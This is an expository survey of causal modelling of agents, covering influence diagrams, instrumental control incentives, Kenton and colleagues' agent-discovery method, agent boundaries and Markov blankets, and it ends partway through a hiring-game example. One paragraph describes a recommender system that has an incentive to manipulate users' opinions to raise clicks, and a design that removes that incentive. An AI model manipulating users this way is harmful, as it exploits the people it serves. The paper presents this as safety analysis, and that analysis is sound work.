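# Identifying which variable an agent controls in a model of its environment

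## Decisions, causes and incentives in a graph

Identifying the variable that an agent controls is a problem in causal modelling that matters to decision theory and AI safety research. A model of an agent describes the world as a set of variables. The agent sets one or a few of them, which changes some of the others and leaves the rest unaffected. The choice is often obvious, as when a firm sets its price or a driver turns the wheel. It can be harder to identify in software, because engineers may build a learning system from several components and train them in separate phases. It may then be unclear which component's output, if any, counts as a choice made for a purpose. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that modellers often assume an answer, and that a wrong assumption can lead to mistakes about safety.

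Their smallest example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). Because the floor is icy, it reaches its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its resulting position is X. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

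The mouse sets only one of the three variables, D. It influences X imperfectly, and it influences U through X. A reader can tell this from the word "choice" in the description, but an observer with only a log of a thousand runs could not. In the log, D is always "right", X is "right" about three times in four, and U is usually 1. Those numbers fit a mouse that picks a direction and sometimes slips, but they also fit a clockwork toy that can only turn right.

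### Equations and interventions

The usual way to represent such a system is with a structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the model as having a set of variables of interest and a separate noise variable for each. For each variable of interest, a function determines its value from its direct causes and its noise variable. The noise variables have a probability distribution under which they are independent of one another, and they are the only source of randomness. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop.

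For the mouse, the noise on X is "grip" with probability 0.75 and "slip" with probability 0.25. X is the same side as D if the noise is "grip" and the opposite side if it is "slip". The noise on U is the side where the cheese lies, and U is 1 when X matches that side. The graph is D → X → U.

An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Pearl writes the intervention that sets X to "right" as do(X = right). In the mouse example, this means picking the mouse up and putting it in the right-hand square. U is then 1 with probability 0.9, and D is unchanged. A *soft* intervention replaces the variable's function with a different function instead of a constant. An example is salting the ice so that the mouse keeps its footing 95% of the time.

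Observing a variable and intervening on it can lead to different conclusions about other variables. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a lawn sprinkler that is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9, written P(sprinkler on | grass healthy) = 0.9. Someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) = 0.5. Turning the sprinkler on, however, does make the grass healthy with probability 0.9. The joint probabilities are compatible with an arrow in either direction, so interventions are needed to determine which is correct.

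### Decisions, utilities and policies

In a structural causal model, every variable already has a function, so an agent has nothing to choose. An influence diagram allows for choice by dividing the graph's nodes into three types. A *decision node* is a variable whose value an agent sets, and the modeller leaves its function blank. A *utility node* is a numerical variable that the agent cares about for its own sake. All other nodes are *chance nodes*. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when choosing.

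The agent fills the blank with a *policy*, a rule that returns a choice based on the available information and, if the agent wants to randomise, some private noise. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, describe the policy as the causal mechanism that the agent supplies. The policy turns the diagram back into an ordinary causal model, from which one can compute the expected utility, meaning the average total of the utility nodes. An optimal policy maximises expected utility.

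The mouse has no information link, so its policy is a single number r, the probability of going right. Its expected utility is 0.30 + 0.40r, which is highest at r = 1. If the mouse could smell where the cheese was before setting off, the modeller would take the cheese's location out of the noise, make it a chance node and draw an information link from it to D. The best policy would then be to head for the cheese, which succeeds if the mouse does not slip, with probability 0.75.

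Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, presents the diagram as something computers can process and people in all walks of life can understand. Analysts worked with a client who had a decision to make, so they didn't need a method for finding the decision node.

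The arrows in those early diagrams recorded probabilistic dependence, which is not quite causation. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the bet is on heads or tails, so a diagram that omits the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any particular toss, betting the other way would have changed whether the bet won. Heckerman and Shachter therefore define cause in terms of decisions. A set of variables C causes x, relative to the decisions available, if those decisions can change x, if they can no longer change x once the values in C are settled, and if no smaller set would do. What counts as a cause therefore depends on the options. Genotype is not among the causes of lung cancer for a person who can only decide whether to smoke, because that decision cannot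 change it, but it would be if the person could also decide to have gene therapy.

Heckerman and Shachter (1995) argue in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that causes exist only relative to a list of decisions, which is odd if causes exist independently of us. They defend this view by criticizing Pearl's approach, which starts from interventions that set one variable and affect no others directly. Suppose someone receives a large sum of money and learns that it is stolen. This changes their wealth, but for most people it also affects their happiness directly, so it is not a clean intervention on wealth. To recognize that, one must already know something about what causes happiness. The argument is good, but their view creates a problem for anyone who wants to *discover* decisions, because the list of decisions has to come first. On Pearl's approach, one can draw the causal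 graph first and then ask which of its nodes is a decision, provided that somebody has specified how to set and measure each variable.

Later work on AI follows Pearl. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, required every arrow in the diagram to be causal. They used the diagrams to predict what an artificial agent would try to learn and to influence, whereas decision analysts had used theirs to give advice. They connect the labels to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, which means predicting a system from its workings, and the intentional stance, which means predicting it from its goals. A plain causal graph can represent the physical stance, and an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*,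 relied on influence diagrams to define honesty in AI systems, and *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gave an algorithm for adding utility nodes to a causal graph.

### Which variables an agent has reason to influence

The labels make it possible to work out which variables the agent would gain by influencing. Under the 2019 paper's definition, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it would do better with the power to set that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, considered this definition too broad. A chess program would always do better if its opponent resigned immediately, so under the 2019 definition it has an incentive to control the resignation even when it cannot cause it. They also required that the agent's decision be able to affect the variable, and Everitt and colleagues (2021) called the revised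 notion an *instrumental control incentive*.

The definition compares two situations. In one, the agent follows an optimal policy and collects utility U. In the other, everything is the same except that X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some alternative d. Write the utility in this second situation as $U_{X_d}$, and write $pa_D$ for what the agent knows when it chooses. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some $pa_D$ that can actually arise and some alternative d give

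$$E[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq E[U \mid pa_D].$$

The optimal mouse goes right and expects 0.70. If X instead had the value it would take when the mouse goes left, the expectation would fall to 0.30, so there is an incentive on X.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, offers a more intuitive reading in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other acts through every other route. There is an incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to utility. If the mouse also leaves tracks in the frost, and the tracks have no effect on the cheese, then a copy of the decision that controlled only the tracks would make no difference to the mouse's utility. The tracks are therefore a side effect and carry no incentive. The mouse would gain from fixing the cheese's location on the right, since its chances would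 rise from 0.70 to 0.75, but the location carries no incentive because nothing the mouse does in this model can move the cheese.

Nobody needs the numbers to rule such cases out. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path, following the arrows, from the decision through X to a utility node:

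$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

X may also be the utility node at the end of the path. One half of the proof covers diagrams without the path. If there is no path from D to X, changing the decision doesn't affect X, and if there is no path from X to U, changing X doesn't affect the utility, so the two expectations are equal in either case. For the other half, suppose a diagram does have the path, each variable along it copies the one before, and all other variables are zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and giving X the value it would have had under 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

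"Admits" is weaker than "has", because the second half of the proof shows only that *some* set of functions produces an incentive, and the functions in a given case may differ. For example, if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse succeeds half the time wherever it ends up, so there is no incentive even though the path D → X → U is still there. A missing path therefore rules out an incentive if the graph is correct, but finding a path is only a reason to look closer. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

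Designers can use the graph to find and remove unwanted incentives. In the 2021 paper's main safety example, a recommender system chooses posts to maximise clicks, and the posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate them. If the designers instead reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes, no path from the decision to the utility runs through the changed opinions, and the incentive disappears.

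### Moving the label

This analysis assumes that someone has already labelled the decision. Suppose a modeller who has watched where the mouse ends up labels its position, X, as the decision instead of D. The three nodes and two arrows stay where they were, but D is now a chance node and the arrow from D to X is an information link. The diagram now treats position as the mouse's choice rather than something it influences to get cheese, so the best policy is to ignore D and always pick the right-hand square. This policy has an expected utility of 0.9, which no mouse on that ice can reach.

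The mistake can also hide an incentive. Suppose the mouse's choice trips a lever, whether or not the mouse then slips, and the lever releases extra cheese. With D as the decision, there is a path from D through the lever to U, and the criterion correctly flags the lever. If the modeller treats X as the decision instead, there is no path from X to the lever, so the modeller concludes that the mouse has no reason to care about it. The theorem holds for both diagrams, and its proof gives no reason to prefer either labelling.

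An observer needs evidence from outside the diagram to justify the label. One way to get it is to move the cheese, let the mouse find out, and see whether its choice changes. Kenton and colleagues represent such experiments by adding mechanism variables, which fix how each ordinary variable depends on its causes.

A model of the world may also be a program that computes, line by line, what happens next. No part of a program is labelled as a decision, and there may not even be a single variable that could be labelled as one.

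## Choosing the variables and where the agent ends

Someone has to choose which variables to measure before moving the cheese and watching the mouse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. Their procedure for finding decisions starts from a list of variables, and a poor list can cause it to put the decision label in an unhelpful place or miss the agent altogether. They have no algorithm for drawing up the list, but they offer some rules.

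### Rules for variables

A model should include the variables that matter to the question, either because an agent might use them to influence the world or because somebody might value them for their own sake. For a system that recommends content, Kenton and colleagues suggest including the content it selects and the user's preferences.

The modeller must also be able to say how to measure and set each variable. This is easy for the mouse's position but harder for its choice. One experimenter might measure the choice by the direction in which the mouse first pushes off, and set it by turning the mouse around, while another might prefer to measure it by where the mouse is looking. Until the modeller settles on a procedure, the claim that D causes X is vague, because different ways of setting the choice could have different effects on the position. Getting the cheese also needs a clear definition.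 If it means eating the cheese, an experimenter can prevent it by snatching the cheese away at the last moment, but if it only means being in the same square as the cheese, nobody can change it without moving the mouse or the cheese.

The same requirement applies to mechanism variables. An experimenter has to be able to change how slippery the ice is and to measure the mouse's policy. Measuring the policy takes many runs because a single run shows only one choice.

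A variable's possible values must cover every outcome without overlapping. "Left" and "right" are not enough if the mouse can also sit still in the middle. Adding "near the cheese" as a value would create an overlap, because the mouse can be on the right and near the cheese at the same time.

Different variables must be logically independent, meaning that no value of one may rule out a value of another. Suppose the modeller records both the mouse's position and its distance from the right-hand wall. No experiment can change one while holding the other fixed. An arrow between them would wrongly represent a relationship that is true by definition as a causal one.

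Kenton and colleagues add that a modeller should keep object-level variables separate from mechanisms. Their example of what happens otherwise is Langlois and Everitt's model of an agent whose actions a human can override, which drew the agent's policy as an ordinary node with an information link from the override. The agent only adapts its policy to how overrides generally work, but a reader could take the link to mean that it sees each override before it acts.

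The model's level of detail is the hardest choice to settle by rule, and it can determine whether the procedure detects an agent. The procedure can detect a decision only if the model includes the utility or a variable on the path from the decision to the utility. Suppose a modeller records only the mouse's choice of direction and its tracks in the frost. The mouse will run the same way however well the frost takes a print, so the modeller will find no sign that it chooses its direction for a reason.

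### The thermometer

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how much depends on the list of variables. A blueprint (B) affects the thermometer somebody builds from it (T), and the thermometer affects whether the reading is correct (C), so the graph is B → T → C. To fill in the details, suppose the designer can draw either a Celsius or a Fahrenheit thermometer, a workshop builds what the drawing shows, and a reading is correct if the thermometer matches the scale people use.

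A first modeller includes all three variables. If people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer will draw a Fahrenheit thermometer. If the workshop starts reading its drawings by the opposite convention and the designer finds out, the designer will draw the opposite of what is wanted. In both cases the designer changes the blueprint because of its effects, so the procedure labels B as a decision and C as a utility. T is a chance node because the workshop keeps following its convention whatever scale people use.

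A second modeller leaves out the blueprint and models only which thermometers the workshop makes (T) and whether they read correctly (C). When people switch scales, the workshop makes different thermometers, so the procedure labels T as a decision made for the sake of C. The two models don't contradict each other, because the mechanism of T means something different in each. In the first, it is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, which doesn't depend on the scale in use. In the second, it is the overall proportion of Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, which includes the designer's response to that scale.

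A third modeller includes the blueprint but not whether the reading is correct. This modeller finds that the designer adjusts the blueprint whenever the workshop changes its conventions, so that it still produces the same kind of thermometer. The model has no variables downstream of the thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer a utility, as if the designer wanted Celsius thermometers for their own sake.

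| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Without the blueprint | (absent) | decision | utility |
| Without the reading | decision | utility | (absent) |

When a modeller leaves out a decision, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions instead, and when a modeller leaves out a utility, its direct causes are labelled as utilities. Leaving out a decision does little harm in the thermometer example, where the blueprint has only one direct effect, but it can do more when a decision has several. In the example where the mouse's choice, D, also trips a lever, suppose that only choosing left trips it. If the modeller leaves out D, the position and the lever both become decisions. The mouse in the diagram can then choose the right-hand square and a tripped lever together, whereas the real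 mouse gets that combination only when it chooses left and slips.

### Cutting a learning system in several places

A modeller also has to say which parts of a system belong to the agent. The agent's boundary can be hard to place in a computer program. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The theory divides the system into an environment, which supplies states and rewards, and an agent, which returns actions. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, asks where that division falls in a program that learns to play video games.

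The game runs in a computer's memory, which also holds a pseudorandom number generator. The game produces a screen of pixels, and a preprocessing step shrinks the image. A neural network then takes the smaller image and estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect if the program takes that action and plays optimally from then on. The agent sees small images if one treats the shrinking as part of the environment, and large ones if one treats it as part of the agent. One can also draw the boundary between agent and environment at the computer's memory, or at other points along the way.

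Moving the cut can change the value of an action, even though the program itself stays the same. If two large screens differ in a detail that affects how well the player can do, but look the same once shrunk, each action has only one value for both screens. If the state includes the pseudorandom number generator, the game contains no chance after the start, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every random event in advance. Jiang lists the optimal policy and its expected reward among the quantities that depend on the cut. The average score of a fixed policy does not depend on it, because anyone can measure that score by running the program many times.

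Even mathematical guarantees about a learning program can change with the cut. Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which are equally likely, and only one available action. The action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program estimates a reward of 0.5 in both, so from its side the problem is the same as one with a single situation and a reward decided by a fair coin. A standard guarantee says that the learned policy's average reward $v$ satisfies

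$$v \geq v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})},$$

where $v^*$ is the best possible average and $C$ measures how thinly the data cover some of the actions. $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared gap between the true expected rewards and the best estimate the program can represent. Here $C$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0. In the coin version the estimate is exactly right, so the guarantee is 0.5. In the version with two situations, the estimate is off by 0.5 each time, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. That is worthless, since rewards are never negative. The program earns 0.5 on average in either case. Jiang avoids the discrepancy by stating the assumptions only in terms of the program's own estimates, averaged over the data, which gives 0.5 under both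 descriptions.

Another of Jiang's examples concerns what an agent has reason to influence. A program takes a series of actions and then receives a reward of 1 with probability p, which depends on the actions and is at least 0.5. If one series gives p = 0.9 and another gives p = 0.6, the program should take the first. In a second version, a hidden state replaces the final lottery. The state is A with probability p and B otherwise, and the program takes one last action. Action a earns 1 in state A, and action b earns 1 in state B. The program's input is the same in both states, so it can do no better than always choose a, which succeeds with probability p, and it should still take the series with p = 0.9.

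If the modeller draws the boundary so that the agent sees the hidden state, the optimal policy changes. The agent then picks the matching action every time and always earns 1, whichever route it took before. The modeller would wrongly conclude that the actual program, which never receives this information, has no reason to raise p. Jiang is concerned with programs that learn by imitation. An expert who can see the hidden state may take any route, so the program may learn nothing from the expert's demonstrations about which route to take.

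The line between agent and environment may also move over time. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent comes to understand and control its environment.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) build these observations into a general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They divide an account of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition requires first making a commitment that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

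For the boundary between agent and environment, Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's results and the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Deciding whether a system is the source of its own actions requires a list of variables, and Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the answer depends on the list. In the example of the mouse and its tracks, an agent appears with one list but not with another.

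Goals are a problem because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill. An agent that valued all outcomes equally could do anything and still act optimally. An observer therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals to take seriously. Whether a system meets the last condition, adaptation, depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that assigns an action to each input is adaptive if its output only has to vary with its input, but not if its response to the same input has to change.

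Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. The argument gives good reason to think that any claim about agency has to name a frame, at least implicitly, but it doesn't show that every system is an agent under some frames and not under others. Some of its premises are only that two reasonable frames sometimes give different answers, and a stone on a hillside might not be an agent under any frame that anyone would seriously defend.

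They also call the choice of frame arbitrary. The thermometer example suggests a milder conclusion. Which variable an agent controls can depend on the frame, but the question is still worth asking because facts determine the labels once the list of variables is fixed. The three modellers use different labels but agree about what happens. When people switch to Fahrenheit, the designer draws a different blueprint, whether or not a particular modeller's list includes the blueprint. Similarly, a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both speeds are matters of fact.

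Some frames are better than others. The model with all three variables can answer the questions the smaller models answer, and is correct in some cases where they are wrong. For example, the model without the correct reading implies that the designer would still want Celsius thermometers after everyone had switched to Fahrenheit. There may be no final frame, since somebody could always add the designer's employer, who might care about correct readings only because accurate thermometers sell. But the modeller can decide where to stop based on what the model is for. Someone who wants to change which thermometers the workshop makes needs to know about the blueprint, but it can be ignored when explaining what thermometers are for. Predicting what Jiang's program will try to influence requires drawing the boundary around the information the program receives.

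The question of which variables and boundaries to choose seems to have an answer once somebody has stated a purpose. Which goals to take seriously is harder to settle. Abel and colleagues mention one possible principle from Dennett's intentional stance, which is to choose the frame that best helps to predict or explain the system. This principle gives no reason to treat the broken thermostat as having a goal, because saying that it wants the room at 20°C predicts nothing that "it is stuck" doesn't. But observers who want to predict different things may still choose different frames, and Abel and colleagues leave the comparison of such principles open. They do note that behaviour doesn't determine goals without intervention, so experiments should at least narrow the choice.

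### Finding boundaries in data

People draw the boundary by hand in all of these examples. One research programme tries to find it automatically by looking for a *Markov blanket*, a notion that Pearl introduced in 1988. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes everything else irrelevant to estimating it. If z stands for the variables inside, b for the blanket and s for everything outside, then

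$$p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\, p(z \mid b).$$

Someone who knows b learns nothing more about z from s. In a causal graph, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour named John phones when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. For someone who knows about both, learning about the burglar doesn't change how likely John is to phone. The blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it is another possible cause of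 the alarm, so if the alarm has gone off, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely.

The mouse's choice D also has a blanket, the mouse's position X. But the utility U has the same blanket, and the blanket of X is D and U. Every variable in the graph has a blanket, so having one doesn't make something an agent.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, face this problem on a much larger scale. They use the free energy principle, a framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed to describe how brains and other organised systems persist. In this framework, a Markov blanket is the boundary of a thing. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every tiny element of a physical system has a blanket at every moment, and that the number of blankets grows extremely fast with the number of elements. Earlier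 work reduced the candidates by requiring that a thing always consist of the same elements. That excludes flames and living bodies, whose matter keeps changing, but still admits any arbitrary stretch of an unlit fuse. Beck and Ramstead drop this requirement and instead look for the division into objects and surroundings that gives the simplest good description of the whole system.

Their algorithm takes as input a series of measurements for each element, such as the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at each point along a fuse. The user sets how many objects to allow for, but doesn't say where they are. For a single object, the algorithm assumes three groups of hidden large-scale variables, with s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior. They change over time according to

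$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f_s(s,b) + \eta_s, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = f_b(s,b,z) + \eta_b, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = f_z(b,z) + \eta_z,$$

where the η terms are independent noise. Because z does not appear in the first equation and s does not appear in the last, the interior and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary.

Each element also has a label at each moment that marks it as environment, boundary or interior. The label determines which group of hidden variables explains the element's measurements. Labels can change, so an object can persist while its matter comes and goes. An element may move from the environment to the boundary and from there to the interior, but it can't skip the boundary.

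To fit the model, the algorithm repeatedly estimates the labels from its current guess at the hidden variables, estimates the hidden variables from the labels, and then updates the parameters that govern both. Beck and Ramstead trained it at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the best score, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. To keep the calculations manageable, they assumed that the large-scale variables follow linear equations and that the chance of a label changing doesn't depend on those variables.

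They tried it on four simulated systems:

- **Newton's cradle**, a row of five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end knocks a ball away at the other. An older method with fixed blankets always picked out the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly at each collision. In another common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and the balls swinging on either side were the object and the environment.
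- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm trained on 200 flames and labelled the burning region as the object, with a boundary at its front and back. In one example the flame went out partway along the fuse, and the object disappeared with it. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse.
- **The Lorenz attractor**, in which a single point moves chaotically and circles first one region and then another. The algorithm labelled the point as object in one region, as environment in the other, and as boundary while it crossed between them.
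- **An artificial cell** that assembles itself from a disordered mass of particles. The algorithm had room for 11 objects and used five, which corresponded to the initial disorder and to earlier and later forms of the membrane and the nucleus.

These divisions of the four systems are sensible, and a method with fixed boundaries could not follow a flame. They are weaker evidence that the method finds a single correct boundary. The cradle has two good solutions that assign different balls to the object, and the method sometimes produced a poor solution for the fuse. The Lorenz system contains only one thing, so "object" and "environment" name two phases of its motion. Beck and Ramstead say that the linear version divides systems sensibly but can't be relied on for prediction.

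### Whether a statistical boundary is an agent's boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues, writing before this algorithm appeared, object to how the free energy literature uses blankets in general. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", an inference tool consisting of the variables a modeller needs to know to estimate another, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that writers treat the first as if it were the second, and that the success of the mathematics doesn't justify this. Showing that a feature of the model is also a feature of the world requires further philosophical premises.

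Bruineberg and colleagues remark that the burglar alarm model could also have included the neighbours' phone batteries. If the modeller adds John's battery as a cause of his call, the battery joins the blanket of the call. John and his phone are the same as before, and only the level of detail in the model has changed. A modeller can therefore change the blanket just by adding a node, which would not be possible if the blanket were a physical boundary.

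Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) defend blankets in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a modelling tool, but they think there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries. Beck and Ramstead defend blankets against the more technical complaints. They use moving boundaries to handle flames and other things that exchange matter with their surroundings, and they choose among the many possible blankets by preferring simpler ones. They consider a label good if it makes future observations less surprising, and don't claim that the result has metaphysical significance. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more pessimistic than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket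 can settle the dispute between internalism and externalism.

In their reply, Beck and Ramstead reasonably defend blankets as a way of finding objects, but they concede most of what matters for finding agents. If a boundary is good because it helps somebody predict, it depends on what that person wants to predict, just as Abel and colleagues' frames do. The algorithm would find a mouse in the same way it finds a flame, and none of the four test systems contains anything that obviously makes choices.

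The equations also keep the same form when s and z are swapped, so a blanket separates two sides without indicating which is the agent, as Beck and Ramstead point out. Suppose the blanket consists of actions, through which the inside affects the outside, and observations, through which the outside affects the inside. Its statistics give the probability of each action given past observations, which is the agent's policy. They also give the probability of each observation given past actions, which Beck and Ramstead describe as the "policy" of the environment. The data on the boundary therefore contain both the rule by which the mouse responds to the smell of cheese and the rule by which the ice responds to the mouse's feet. To find out which rule is a choice, an experimenter has to change what the responses lead to and see which rule changes as a result.

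## Testing which variables adapt to a changed world

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast a firm that charges the most profitable price with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A record of prices, profits and water flow would not show which one is an agent, because each is perfectly suited to producing a certain result. But if customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

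Changing the conditions can also distinguish goals that usually lead to the same behaviour. As long as the cheese is nearly always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese behaves just like a mouse that likes the right-hand square. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores goals by how well they predict behaviour under one set of conditions. It suggests that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish a system's true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour so far.

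Kenton and colleagues (preprint 2022, published 2023) turn the idea into three algorithms. Algorithm 1 uses experimental results to draw a graph of which variables respond to which. Algorithm 2 uses that graph to label the decisions and utilities. Algorithm 3 takes a labelled diagram and works out which responses an experimenter should find.

### Mechanism variables

Putting the mouse in the right-hand square changes its position, X, on a single run, whereas salting the ice changes how X depends on the mouse's choice, D, on every run. A mechanism variable represents how an ordinary, *object-level* variable depends on its direct causes, so salting the ice changes the mechanism variable for X.

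The mouse example has three mechanisms. The mechanism of X, written $\tilde X$, is the probability p that the mouse keeps its footing. $\tilde U$ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, calls them the iciness, the cheese distribution and the policy.

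A *mechanised causal graph* contains both the object-level variables and their mechanisms. The object-level arrows are those of the ordinary causal graph, D → X → U, and never form a loop. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism, with an arrow from the mechanism to the variable. Mechanisms may also have arrows between them, and these can form loops because two agents may each adapt to the other's policy.

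An arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ means that the mouse changes its policy when the ice changes. It points the opposite way to the arrow from D to X, as if the ice had affected the mouse before the mouse stepped on it. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with a program that repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play, X, and receives a reward, U. In a graph that shows two rounds separately, every arrow runs forward in time. The machines' odds in round one affect that round's reward, which affects the program's policy in round two. Omitting the first round's choice and reward leaves a direct arrow from the odds in round one to the policy in round two. Merging the two rounds then means that the odds are set in both rounds and the policy is measured in round two, after the program has had a chance to learn. The resulting graph has an arrow from the odds, $\tilde U$, to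 the policy, $\tilde X$, even though X affects U within each round.

The statistician Philip Dawid drew a similar graph in a 2002 paper on influence diagrams. He gave each variable a parameter that fixed its distribution, and acknowledged that the parameters might depend on one another, but didn't study those dependences. He has continued to favour graphs with extra nodes for intervention, and suggests in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) that they are the cleanest way to represent causality.

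The arrows between mechanisms came from game theory. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, asked when one player has to know another's policy to choose well, and recorded the answers as arrows between decisions. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, then gave every variable in a game a mechanism, and drew an arrow into an agent's policy from each mechanism the agent needs to consider. In these *mechanised games*, the modeller labels the decision variables in advance, and only policies can have incoming arrows. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to recover them from the arrows.

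Much of the work on causality in machine learning assumes *independent causal mechanisms*, meaning that there are no arrows between mechanisms. Changing one mechanism then leaves the others as they were, and knowing one gives no information about the others. In the standard example, the same physical law relates altitude to temperature in every country, even though some countries are more mountainous than others. The mouse violates the assumption because its policy depends on the ice. Kenton and colleagues hope that researchers can use their first algorithm to find where the assumption fails and rely on it elsewhere.

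### Changes before and after the agent settles on a policy

Whether an agent adapts to a change depends on whether it can find out about it in time. Hammond and colleagues distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which the agents know about when they choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, which come too late for them to respond.

Suppose the mouse has learned to go right, and somebody lowers p from 0.75 to 0.25 for a single run, so that the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it did not choose. The mouse cannot adapt to the change in that one run, so it still goes right and gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If p is 0.25 on every run, the mouse can learn to go left, which raises the probability to 0.70.

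In a mechanised graph, pre-policy interventions are changes to mechanisms and post-policy interventions are changes to object-level variables. The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by making the same change on every run, then waits until the mouse has finished learning before measuring its policy. An exact measurement would take infinitely many runs. The experimenter intervenes on an object-level variable by changing it on one later run. This works as long as the mouse learns only from earlier runs and can't anticipate the change.

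When there are several agents, a change that affects one may also change another's policy. In an example that Hammond and colleagues take from economics, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm uses an automated hiring system that has access to the worker's education but not to whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. Getting a job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Half of all workers are hard-working.

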